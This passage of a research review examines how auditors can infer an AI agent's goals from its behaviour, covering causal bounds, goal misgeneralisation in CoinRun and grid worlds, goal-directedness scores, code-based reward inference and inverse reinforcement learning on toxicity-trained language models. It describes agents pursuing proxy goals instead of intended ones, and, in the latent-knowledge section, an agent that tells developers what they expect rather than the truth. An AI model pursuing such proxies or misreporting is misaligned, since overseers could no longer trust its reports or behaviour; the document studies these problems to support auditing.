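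Theorem 2 covers agents that are grounded in several environments. For each decision, the observer uses the best bound from any of the environments, so the result is never worse than with one environment. Suppose the new setting fixes both high blood pressure and a low-salt diet. In the original data, 90% had high blood pressure and half followed the diet, independently of each other, so only 45% matched on both and nothing can be ruled out. If the agent also learned from a trial that put everyone on the diet, 90% of the patients in that trial match, and a lead of just over 0.11 in the trial is enough to rule a decision out. The extra environments here narrow down what the agent believes, whereas in the earlier results on watching one agent in several environments they narrowed down its reward.

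### Shifts that are only partly known

The results so far assume that the observer and the agent both know exactly what has changed, but often they don't. A hospital might tell the AI that its new patients differ in blood pressure without saying how. Theorem 3 shows that in this case the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the data, because the preference gap can be anywhere between −1 and 1. The AI might take the message to mean that every patient's blood pressure has switched from high to low or the reverse, and it has never seen how any of them respond in that condition.

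Telling the AI more makes it more predictable. Suppose it learns that in the new hospital, which treats older people, 90% have high blood pressure instead of 40%, but it doesn't learn why. Theorem 4 gives a bound for this case. For patients with high blood pressure, the injection's advantage over the tablet is at least

1 − (2 − 0.4 − 0.2) / 0.9 ≈ −0.56

Here 0.4 is the share of the original patients who had high blood pressure and recovered with the injection, and 0.2 is the share who had high blood pressure and did not recover with the tablet. The corresponding bound on the tablet's advantage is −1, so again neither treatment can be ruled out. If 80% of the original patients had had high blood pressure and the recovery rates were the same, the bound on the injection's advantage would be 1 − (2 − 0.8 − 0.4) / 0.9, or about 0.11, and the tablet would be ruled out.

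Unlike Theorem 1, this bound isn't tight. The AI may be predictable in cases where the test fails.

### Loosening the assumptions

No real agent is perfectly grounded, so Bellot, Richens and Everitt allow the agent's beliefs about the old environment to differ from the truth by a limited amount, and take the worst case over all beliefs within that limit. If the agent's probability for any event can be wrong by up to 0.1, they estimate by random sampling that the bounds in the medical example fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. The exact worst cases are slightly lower, at −0.6 and −0.9, since an error of 0.1 can lower each share in the formula by at most that much. They also allow for an agent that notices a difference between two decisions only when it exceeds a threshold λ. The observer can then rule out a decision only if the bound is above λ instead of above zero.

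A wrong assumption about the goal does much more damage. The agent may have learned to pursue something that only correlates with the utility the developers recorded. If nothing is known about how the two are related, the preference gap could take any value. Suppose instead that whenever a patient recovers, the AI's own measure also counts this as a success at least 90% of the time. The bounds are then 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 for the injection and 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82 for the tablet.

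They correctly present this as evidence that behaviour could be bounded even when the goal is only approximately known, but bounds of this form can never rule anything out. Each is the product of two probabilities minus 1, so it can't exceed zero, even if the agreement is 100%. The assumption limits how often the AI misses a real recovery but not how often it counts a failure as a success, so an AI that counted every failed tablet as a success would satisfy it. To rule out an action, an auditor would need limits on both kinds of error and would have to justify them without direct access to the agent's goal.

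Knowing something about the causes at work, by contrast, makes behaviour in new situations easier to predict. In the medical example, the difficulty comes from the hidden patient type, which affects both blood pressure and recovery. Without such a hidden factor, the patients who already had high blood pressure would be representative of the rest, the injection's advantage would be exactly 0.5, and the AI would choose it. The paper proves that a weaker version of this assumption gives tighter bounds. However, the assumption has to hold in the agent's internal model as well as in reality, so the paper suggests telling the agent about it so that it can update.

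The bounds have limits even when the assumptions hold. They may be unreliable where feedback matters, because the rules of a structural causal model can't form loops. They also assume unlimited data, and they don't cover agents trained never to take certain actions whatever the expected utility. Such agents would be easier to predict in some respects but would need a different analysis.

### The agent's own view of fairness and harm

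An auditor might also want to know whether an agent regards its own decisions as fair. Bellot, Richens and Everitt say an agent considers a decision fair to someone if, under its internal model, it expects the same utility for that person as it would if they belonged to a different group, such as another gender. Their Theorem 5 shows that the agent's behaviour provides no useful evidence of whether it does. If 70% of the patients in one group recover with a treatment, the agent could believe that anywhere from none to all of them would have recovered had they belonged to the other group, so the difference it perceives could be anything from −0.7 to 0.3.

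For any data, this range has a width of 1 and includes zero. So an observer can never show that the agent sees its decision as unfair, or that it sees the decision as nearly fair. The data can't settle the question because nobody observes the same person in both groups.

The paper's introduction claims more broadly that an AI's perception of the fairness and harm of its decisions provably can't be inferred from behaviour alone. Its theorems show that behaviour does give some information about harm, which they measure by how often the agent believes that a patient would have been better off under the other treatment. Behaviour limits this frequency but doesn't determine it exactly. In the medical example, 60% of patients recover with the injection and 40% with the tablet, so a grounded AI must believe that at least 20% would recover with the injection but not with the tablet. By this definition,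 an AI that nevertheless gave everyone the tablet would be knowingly harming at least those patients.

Another definition of fairness also gives informative bounds. It is based on how expected utility across the whole population would change if group membership changed and everything else stayed fixed. The data reveal part of the answer because some of the population already belong to each group. An auditor making claims about an agent's view of fairness therefore has to choose the definition carefully, since behaviour can test one of these definitions and not the other.

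### Agents that must have accurate models

The theorem treats all internal models that fit the data as possible, but an agent that performs well in many environments can't have just any model. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* cites a 2024 result by Richens and Everitt that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for agents that can achieve many different goals, and gives algorithms for extracting the world model from the agent's policy and goals. IRL instead infers the goal from a policy and a world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents whose choices involve chance and to environments they can only partly observe.

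These results make highly capable agents more predictable than the medical AI. If an agent has a known goal and an accurate causal model, it will do whatever is in fact best for that goal, and an observer who knows the environment can work out what that is. But the observer needs evidence that the agent is capable across enough environments or goals, and the medical AI had shown this in only one. The algorithms for recovering an agent's world model also need its goal as an input. If IRL needs the world model to infer the goal, an observer can't get both from the same behaviour without assuming one of them.

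The observer could also ask the agent. If the medical AI is a language model, the hospital could ask which treatment it would choose if every patient took the second drug. Bellot, Richens and Everitt don't use what AI systems say about themselves, because it isn't obvious that these statements will match what the systems do.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows why developers can't simply train an agent to answer such questions honestly. Its example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers can check its answers about the measurements, but not about whether the sun was shining, because they have no record of it. Training rewards answers that the developers judge to be true, so an honest agent would do well, but so would an agent that predicts the developers' judgments.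 The two can behave identically during training and then give different answers when the developers are wrong. If the thermometer breaks and shows a heatwave, the honest agent might report that it was cloudy, while the other would report the sunshine that the developers expect.

It has been proved that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback during training is always correct. The proof doesn't show that dishonest agents are common.

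Experiments on language models are more encouraging. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that highly capable models, unlike early ones, behave consistently enough for it to be useful to describe them as having beliefs, and that the beliefs attributed to them predict their behaviour well. This supports the assumption that a highly capable model acts as if it had a stable picture of the world. The paper also warns against assuming that language models generalise to new scenarios in the way people do. An auditor who asks the medical AI about the second drug should therefore treat its answer as a prediction, and test it by giving the AI simulated patients who take the drug.

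## Experiments on reinforcement-learning agents in simulated environments

The medical AI in the previous section is hypothetical. In video games and grid worlds, researchers can train a real agent, record its training reward, and then rearrange the environment to see which objective its behaviour follows.

### The coin and the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game with randomly generated levels. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play the game from screen pixels. The agents received a reward of 10 only for touching the coin, which also ended the level. In the training levels the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Training used 100,000 different levels, so an agent had to learn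 to handle obstacles in general rather than memorise a route.

The researchers then put the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than its training reward. They distinguish it from a capability failure, where the agent dies or gets stuck.

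An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so its score needs a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, while a program that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%. They attributed the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, and they recorded it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues instead used the rate at which a player would hit an invisible coin as their baseline. Their agents hit the real coin more often than this baseline predicts, so the coin may still have attracted them a little.

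Nothing in the training levels could have revealed the problem, just as the corridor robot's walks could not show whether it was after the gem or the right-hand end. In a training level, any run that touches the coin also reaches the end, so any planner that responds only to what runs earn will produce the same policy from a reward of 10 for either. The recorded runs D are then equally probable under the two rewards, and Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them where they started:

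P(coin | D) / P(end | D) = P(coin) / P(end)

Langosco and colleagues compare this to what Amin and Singh call experimental unidentifiability, ambiguity that watching the agent in another environment can resolve.

Moving the coin lets an observer quickly tell which of the two objectives an agent is pursuing. Suppose an agent that pursues the coin gets it in 95% of levels, and an agent that pursues the end of the level gets it by accident in 55%. A missed coin is then nine times as probable if the agent is pursuing the end than if it is pursuing the coin. Misgeneralisation also fell sharply when the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, and it fell further when they used more such levels.

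"Reach the end" is ambiguous, because the agent might have been heading for the wall that always stood there. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it walked through and kept moving right, so its behaviour matched "move right" rather than "go to the wall". They also examined the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward and guides the training of the policy. Its estimates were highest at the wall, and a coin's presence had no discernible effect on them. An auditor who took these estimates as a reading of the agent's goal would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

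The same thing happened in other games. Agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner after the researchers moved the cheese. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so it had generalised by colour and not by shape. In a third game, agents were rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The training behaviour was some evidence against the simplest wrong answer, that the agents cared only about keys, because such agents would have had no reason to open chests. But it could not show how they would weigh keys against chests once keys were plentiful.

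### Keeping more than one reward in play

Stuart Armstrong, whose impossibility theorem concerns the same kind of ambiguity, led the CoinRun follow-up. The agent kept two possible rewards after training instead of settling on one. It first learned which screens came with a reward in ordinary training levels. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without reward information, and saved what it saw in the first 50 steps of each. An algorithm compared the new screens with the old ones and produced the two candidate rewards, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

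Armstrong and colleagues used the pair of rewards in two ways. A "prudent" agent maximised the average of both. A second agent showed a person one typical high-scoring image for each reward, and the person picked the image with the coin. That agent then trained for 100,000 more steps on the new levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

| Player | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
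| Program that always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| Agent that averages both rewards | 65.4% |
| Agent with one human choice between them | 71.7% |

The human choice is a normative assumption of a single bit. Watching more levels could not have replaced it, because both candidates fit the training rewards and only the designers' intention favours the coin. The paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", overstates these results. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, the test covered one game, and the algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check it. But the first half of the method would also suit an auditor, because it produces candidate rewards that agree on the known data, and the situations where they disagree are the ones worth testing.

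### Agents and devices

Both of these experiments take it for granted that the player pursues something. Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed a way to test this in 2018, by comparing two kinds of explanation for an observed path. An agent chooses moves to reach a goal, whereas a device follows a fixed rule from what it senses to what it does. The observer works out how probable the path is under each kind of explanation, averaged over all the goals or rules on offer:

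p_agent(τ) = Σ P(τ | R) · P(R), summed over reward functions R

p_device(τ) = Σ P(τ | d) · P(d), summed over devices d

These averages are the agent mixture and the device mixture. If the path is more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture, the system counts as acting like a goal-seeker. The same calculation gives a probability for each goal, so Bayesian IRL is one of its steps.

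Langosco and colleagues used this comparison to define goal misgeneralisation. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid, where every accessible square was a possible goal and all were equally likely in advance. A device could sense only whether the square ahead of it was empty, a wall, the start or the goal. Both kinds of explanation allowed for random mistakes. In the results below, a lower number means that the mixture predicts the path better.

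| Path | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | Over 0.99 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30.0 | Over 0.99 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | Over 0.99 |

The calculation classifies the path to the wrong place, but not the aimless path, as goal-directed, as the researchers intended. However, they scripted these paths to imitate their trained networks' behaviour, so the test shows only that the calculation sorts clear cases correctly. They also limited what the devices could observe. A device that knew its position could reproduce any of the direct paths exactly by following a list with one move for each square.

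The goal would usually still be the better explanation, because it is a shorter description than the list of moves. If all such lists are equally likely beforehand, each new square on the path adds ln 4, or about 1.4 nats, to the list's description length, since the list must specify one of four moves. Specifying one goal out of roughly 400 takes about 6 nats, and each step where two moves are equally good adds at most 0.7. After a dozen squares, the goal gives the shorter description. "Agent" in this sense therefore means that a goal compresses the behaviour, and does not imply that the network represents a goal.

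Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to choose a sensible prior over objectives and that the sums become intractable in large environments.

### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a graded score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that the system pursues a utility function U than by guessing at random. The observer may assume whatever level of competence fits best:

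MEG(π, U) = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/k) ) ]

The sum is over the system's decisions, k is the number of options at each decision, and E is the average over the behaviour of the real policy π. The policy π_β is the maximum-entropy policy, which for a single decision is the Boltzmann rule. It is the most random of all policies that achieve the same average utility.

Their example is a mouse in a corridor with cheese at the left or right end. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The predicted probability of moving towards the cheese is

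e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

and it best matches the mouse when it equals 0.8, which happens at β = ln 2. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

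Doubling the utility doesn't change the score, because β halves to compensate. Reversing the utility doesn't change it either, since β can be negative. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, and they note that one could give worse-than-random performance a negative score. As it stands, a high score shows that the cheese affects the mouse's movements, but not whether the mouse seeks or avoids it.

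When the utility function is unknown, the observer defines a class of candidates and takes the highest score among them. For a mouse that may care in some unknown way about getting the cheese, only three candidates matter: preferring cheese, preferring no cheese, and being indifferent. In larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust it by gradient ascent. This search may not find the best utility function, so its result is a lower bound on the highest score.

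They tried both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent must reach a goal square without stepping onto a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it off course. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored an optimal policy each time:

| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Best score found with the reward unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
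| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly falls as the goal gets easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of trying. The score for the reward found by the search stays high because the policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicts this better than the true reward does. This is a problem for inferring a goal by picking the best predictor. With four goal squares, the best-predicting reward scored nearly twice as high as the reward for which the policy was optimal. If someone walled off the nearest squares, an agent optimal for the true reward would go to the others, but an agent optimal for the narrower reward would not. In the first row, the search found a reward that predicted behaviour worse than the true one, presumably because it stopped early.

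The score also depends on the kind of mistakes an agent makes. MacDermott and colleagues tested policies that usually made the best move but sometimes moved at random. With random moves 10% of the time, the score for the true reward was only 2.4, although the best score with the reward unknown was still 26.1. The true reward probably scores low because the assumed planner rarely makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward, while a random move is as likely to take the agent off the cliff as on a harmless detour. The best-fitting β must then be low, which makes the prediction vague in every state.

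The paper proves that if a decision affects a target only through an intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high on the intermediate variable as on the target. Long-term goals therefore show up in short-term behaviour, which helps an auditor who can't wait to see the outcome. However, the score cannot distinguish what an agent pursues for its own sake from what it pursues as a means to something else.

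MacDermott and colleagues also warn that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions if the class of utilities is flexible enough, so scoring a language model with respect to the text it writes would be uninformative. The score also covers only the situations the system was in, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" would get the same score in the training levels of CoinRun.

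### Rewards written as program code

Neural-network rewards are hard to read, even when they predict well. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) instead infers the reward as a short Python program. The researchers give a language model runs by an expert and by a random player, and it writes several functions meant to score expert states high and other states low. A program then tests each function and returns the states that the function got wrong to the language model, which writes a corrected version. The best functions go on to the next round, for up to 100 rounds. In some experiments, the researchers also train an agent on the best function so far and add its runs to the examples that should score low.

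The method works well with little data in BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball". From eight expert runs per level, it found reward functions that ranked all expert states above all others, including states from runs it had not seen. Sapora and colleagues then trained new agents on these functions. On a task that combined many levels, these agents succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for agents trained on the true reward. GAIL, an older method that trains a neural network to recognise expert behaviour, reached 31% with 2,000 expert runs per level.

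Three of the 20 levels were new, so they could not have been in the language model's training data. Almost no agent succeeded on two of them even with the true reward, so only the third gives an informative comparison. In that level, the agent had to open the door whose colour matched a key, and agents succeeded 35% of the time with the inferred reward and 79% with the true reward. One level is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the concern that the language model's familiarity with the other levels contributed to the results there.

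They also tested the method on simulated robots and phones. On four robot-walking tasks, agents trained on reward functions written with GPT-4o earned between 77% and 97% of the return of agents trained on the true reward. On the phone, the method used 8 to 12 demonstrations of each clock-app task, such as setting a timer.

Code that gives good training results may still not match the true reward, and in several cases it clearly did not. In a level where the agent had to open two doors in a set order, the method often proposed a reward that ignored the order. In another, where the agent had to carry two balls to particular rooms, some reward functions only checked that it had picked them up and put them down. Sapora and colleagues correctly say that adding a suitable counterexample fixes such errors, but this requires someone to know what the error is.

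One of the published BabyAI reward functions has a subtler mismatch. It gives a reward of 100 when the target is directly in front of the agent, which ends the level, and otherwise 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance to the target. An agent standing beside the target without facing it receives 0.5 per step. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.999, waiting one step before finishing is worth 0.5 + 0.999 × 100 = 100.4, compared with 100 for finishing at once. The optimal policy is therefore to wait beside the target until time is nearly up. Potential-based shaping would have avoided this. Agents can still train well on a function like this because it guides them to the right place. On some levels, they did better with the inferred rewards than with the true one. In a level that asked for a door in a particular location, agents succeeded every time with the inferred reward and 39% of the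 time with the true one, which rewarded only success.

For a hopping robot, the code gives a bonus when the number in position 5 of the robot's state is positive, because it is usually positive in expert states. The comments also describe a bonus for negative numbers in positions 0 and 1, but the code lowers the reward in that case. Someone who trusted the comments would get the reward wrong, and even someone who read every line correctly would not learn what the robot is trying to do. The timer program is much more useful to a reader. It gives the full reward once the right digits are on the screen, whether or not the timer is running, and someone who wanted a running timer would immediately notice that the reward doesn't require one.

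The method relies heavily on the language model's expectations about what tasks look like, which Sapora and colleagues credit for the small number of runs needed. These expectations act as a normative assumption. They should help when an agent's objective is one that people would write down, but they could mislead when training has produced a stranger objective.

### A language model in a grid world

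Language-model agents are given a goal in their prompt, but they may also have other tendencies from training. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B to walk to a goal square, one step at a time, on grids that it could see in full. The model made an optimal move 97% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 79% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to the appearance of particular grids.

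They then added a key and a door. When the door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, it took the key in 67% of runs. This resembles the behaviour of the agents that hoarded keys, except that here the prompt stated the objective. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the prompt did not fully override this association. The key hardly affected success on the two-route grids, where the model reached the goal in 71% of runs with the key present and 75% without it. With about 100 runs of each kind, that gap could easily be chance.

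An agent may make a wrong move because it has a different goal or because it misrepresents the grid, and we can't distinguish between the two from behaviour alone. The researchers therefore trained probes, small classifiers that predict what each square contains from the model's internal activations. A neural-network probe classified about 70% of squares correctly. It placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions on average but was poor at locating walls. Accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned about its move. In contrast, a probe for plans predicted the next move correctly 42% of the time before reasoning and 66% after it, compared with 25% for guessing.

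Arghal and colleagues used the decoded grids to test whether the model's mistakes made sense given what it seemed to believe. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. They conclude that much of the failure comes from an imprecise internal picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the 58% is hard to interpret without a chance baseline. On an open grid, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so a wrong move will often be right on an inaccurate decoded grid by luck. The decoded grids also predicted the model's moves less well overall, with 83% of moves optimal on them against 87% on the real grids. Accepting any move that was optimal for one of several plausible positions raised the 83% above 87%, but a looser test would raise it in any case.

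The probes show that the activations contain information about the grid, but not whether the model uses it. To test this, the researchers replaced activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal stood elsewhere. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had worked, did not affect the model's moves. The moves changed only when activations were replaced in all layers at once, either at the grid description or just before the answer. The researchers therefore leave the causal link between the decoded beliefs and the behaviour as an open problem.

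### Whether goal-directedness can be measured

Rajcic and Søgaard use MacDermott and colleagues' mouse example to argue that no score of goal-directedness is objective. If there is no cheese in the grid, every strategy is equally good at getting cheese, so a wandering mouse looks the same as a searching one. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, random movement is optimal for a mouse that wants to reach black holes. They argue that whether we call that mouse goal-directed depends on how we choose to model its options.

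When every policy earns the same utility, as in a grid with no cheese, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is zero, because the maximum-entropy prediction is uniformly random and does no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard object that every behaviour in such a grid then counts as equally goal-directed towards cheese. But a defender of predictive measures can fairly reply that a zero means only that this grid provides no evidence, and that adding cheese could provide it.

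Some goals are harder to tell apart. A mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it may want to eat the cheese now or have it for later. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that distinguishing two goals that differ by one clause is very difficult in general unless somebody has defined both precisely. The defender can treat this as the CoinRun problem again. An experimenter can swap the cheese and watch if the two descriptions predict different behaviour somewhere, and if they never do, no prediction depends on the choice between them. But such clauses are unlimited, so someone still has to decide which differences are worth testing, and the score doesn't help with that.

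The objection about several agents is strongest for deployed systems. When two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the simple causal diagrams behind the score cannot contain such a loop. Methods from game theory can handle it, but they assume in advance whether the mice cooperate or compete, and the amount of computation grows exponentially. An observer can treat the second mouse as part of the environment as long as its habits stay fixed, but people who deal with an AI system change their habits in response to it.

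Some of the dispute is about the word "objective". MacDermott and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. Two auditors who agree on the variables, the candidate utilities and the situations will compute the same score, and the system's later behaviour can show that both are wrong. The auditors still choose those inputs, which MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge by describing the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides. A defender of the score can accept Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion that it only shows how well a model fits a system, and reply that an auditor needs a fit that holds when the situation changes. MacDermott and colleagues suggest testing for this by intervening on the environment, on the idea that true goals would still predict behaviour after a shift and spurious ones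 would not, but they leave the test to future work.

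## Experiments on language models trained on a known reward

In the grid-world study, the language model got its goal from the prompt. Sonali Parbhoo's group at Imperial College London instead gave models a goal through training, then tried to infer it from their outputs. In each of three linked studies, the group trained small language models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier to supply the reward. The group then fitted a reward that scores the trained models' outputs above those of the models before training, and compared this fitted reward with the classifier.

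### Agreement with the classifier

Joselowitz and colleagues first tried the method on a toy task. They trained Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, to complete short sentences with an adjective. The reward was about 0.5 for a non-toxic adjective and about -0.5 for a toxic one, with random noise of up to 0.2 either way. Before training, 151 of the model's 500 completions used a toxic adjective. Afterwards none did, and 499 used a non-toxic one.

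To fit the weights of their linear reward, they take pairs of outputs and let x be the reward of the later model's output minus that of the earlier model's:

loss = −x if x > 0

loss = −2x if x < 0

If the learned reward scores a toxic output 3 points above its non-toxic counterpart, the loss rises by 6, but scoring the non-toxic output 3 points higher lowers the loss by only 3. Joselowitz and colleagues chose this asymmetry so that the fit would put the most weight on avoiding a preference for toxic outputs.

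The fitted reward classified the toy sentences with a precision of 0.75 (the share of sentences it labelled positive that were positive) and a recall of 0.90 (the share of positive sentences it found). Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was 0.40. If the researchers ranked the sentences by the noisy reward, even a perfect classifier would reach only about 0.5, because the noise makes the order within each class random.

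In the main experiment, they trained Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters against a toxicity classifier. They tested the inferred rewards on 500 online comments, half of which people had labelled toxic. Their accuracy figures conflict, and the 2025 revision of the paper keeps all of them:

| Part of the paper | 70M model | 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | "up to 85%" for the best model | |
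| Main results | 84.15% | 88.52% |
| Error analysis on the test comments | 74.6% | 84.6% |

The last row averages each reward's accuracy on non-toxic and toxic comments. The 70M model's reward recognised 99.2% of the non-toxic comments but only 50% of the toxic ones, while the 410M model's reward recognised 74.0% and 95.2%. The larger model's average rounds to the 85% in the abstract. The error analysis is a safer guide than the average because it shows which comments each reward got wrong.

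All of these figures measure agreement with human labels, but the training reward was the classifier. The 410M reward agreed with the classifier on 72.0% of the test comments. A reward that treated every comment as non-toxic would have agreed on 64.2%, as Joselowitz and colleagues found when one of their fits failed in this way. Agreement with the classifier is the closest measure of whether IRL recovered the training reward, and on this measure the successful fit was only about eight points better than a constant reward.

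Part of the disagreement may come from the cut-off. The loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the pairs can't determine which reward value should separate toxic from non-toxic comments. Joselowitz and colleagues set the cut-off at zero. Their failed 70M reward averaged about 406 for one class of comment and 407 for the other, with a spread of about 1. Every comment therefore fell on the same side of zero, although the reward did separate the classes slightly.

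The two rewards also differ on individual sentences. One comment told someone to stop changing a Wikipedia page and ended with an insult. When the researchers deleted the insult, the classifier's reward rose from 1.28 to 4.13. The 410M reward rose from −8.74 to −2.27, which still scored the harmless request as toxic. The 70M reward hardly changed (1.37 to 1.39).

On 14.6% of the test comments, the 410M reward matched the human label and the classifier did not. Joselowitz and colleagues present this as better toxicity detection, which would be useful in a content filter. In an audit, however, it means that the inferred reward differs from the one used to train the model. The language model's features may contain information about toxicity that the classifier's do not, or human labels may have been used to fit the reward.

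### Choosing the pairs

In the toy task, Joselowitz and colleagues paired non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the earlier one. This selection leaves out 349 of the earlier model's 500 outputs and builds the difference in toxicity into the data. If training had changed nothing, and the model produced 30% toxic adjectives both before and after, the same selection would still yield a reward that penalises toxicity, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the model was averse to it.

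The main experiment may have the same problem. Each step of the fit uses 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences from a pool of 1,500, which the paper describes as comments from Jigsaw, a public dataset with human toxicity labels. If the human labels decided which sentences counted as preferred, the procedure is ordinary supervised training of a toxicity classifier. Other passages instead describe the sentences as model outputs from before and after training. The fits failed when reinforcement learning had barely reduced toxicity, which suggests that model outputs mattered at least in those cases.

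Patel and colleagues use a cleaner rule, which counts the trained model's output as preferred whatever it contains. They collected 20,000 pairs for each of four models with between 135 million and 410 million parameters. However, they kept only prompts likely to provoke toxic text. Choosing prompts is less serious than choosing outputs, because if training hadn't changed the model, its outputs from before and after training would still be similar and the fit would find nothing. But the auditor still has to know which kind of behaviour to test.

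They measured how much this matters by varying the share of pairs in which the earlier model's output was toxic and the later model's was not. The fewer such pairs there were, the less closely the inferred reward matched the classifier. An auditor who didn't suspect toxicity and used everyday prompts would get mostly pairs of harmless texts, and so a less faithful reward.

### Learning from the pairs that the reward gets wrong

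Patel and colleagues' method, failure-aware IRL, gives extra weight to failures, which are pairs whose two outputs the current reward puts in the wrong order or scores almost equally. A second version, which uses toxicity labels, also counts a pair as a failure if the reward puts either output on the wrong side of zero. The extra weight starts at 10 and decays. Failures also face a stricter condition, which is a larger margin in the maximum-margin version and a lower temperature in the maximum-entropy version. The version without labels treats 20% of pairs as failures at first and reduces that share to zero over 100 rounds.

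Patel and colleagues prove that the stricter margin shrinks the set of rewards that fit the data, and conclude that it reduces ambiguity. The theorem is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the margin is 0.8 for ordinary pairs and 1.6 for failures. If a reward meets the ordinary margin on every pair, doubling all its weights makes it meet the stricter margin too, without changing how it ranks outputs. The stricter margin therefore excludes some scalings of a reward but no ranking that the ordinary margin allows. The theorem also assumes a linear reward, whereas Patel and colleagues used a small neural network on top of sentence features in their experiments.

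Any benefit must therefore be shown by experiment. The results below are for Pythia-410M. F1 combines precision and recall, and AUC is the probability that the reward scores a random non-toxic text above a random toxic one. The last column gives the distance between the reward and the classifier's scores, ignoring differences of scale and baseline. A distance of 0 is a perfect match and 2 is an exact reversal, while two unrelated sets of normally distributed scores would be about 1.4 apart.

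| Method | F1 | AUC | Distance from the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Standard, maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware with labels, maximum margin | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Failure-aware with labels, maximum entropy | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware without labels, maximum margin | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Failure-aware without labels, maximum entropy | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

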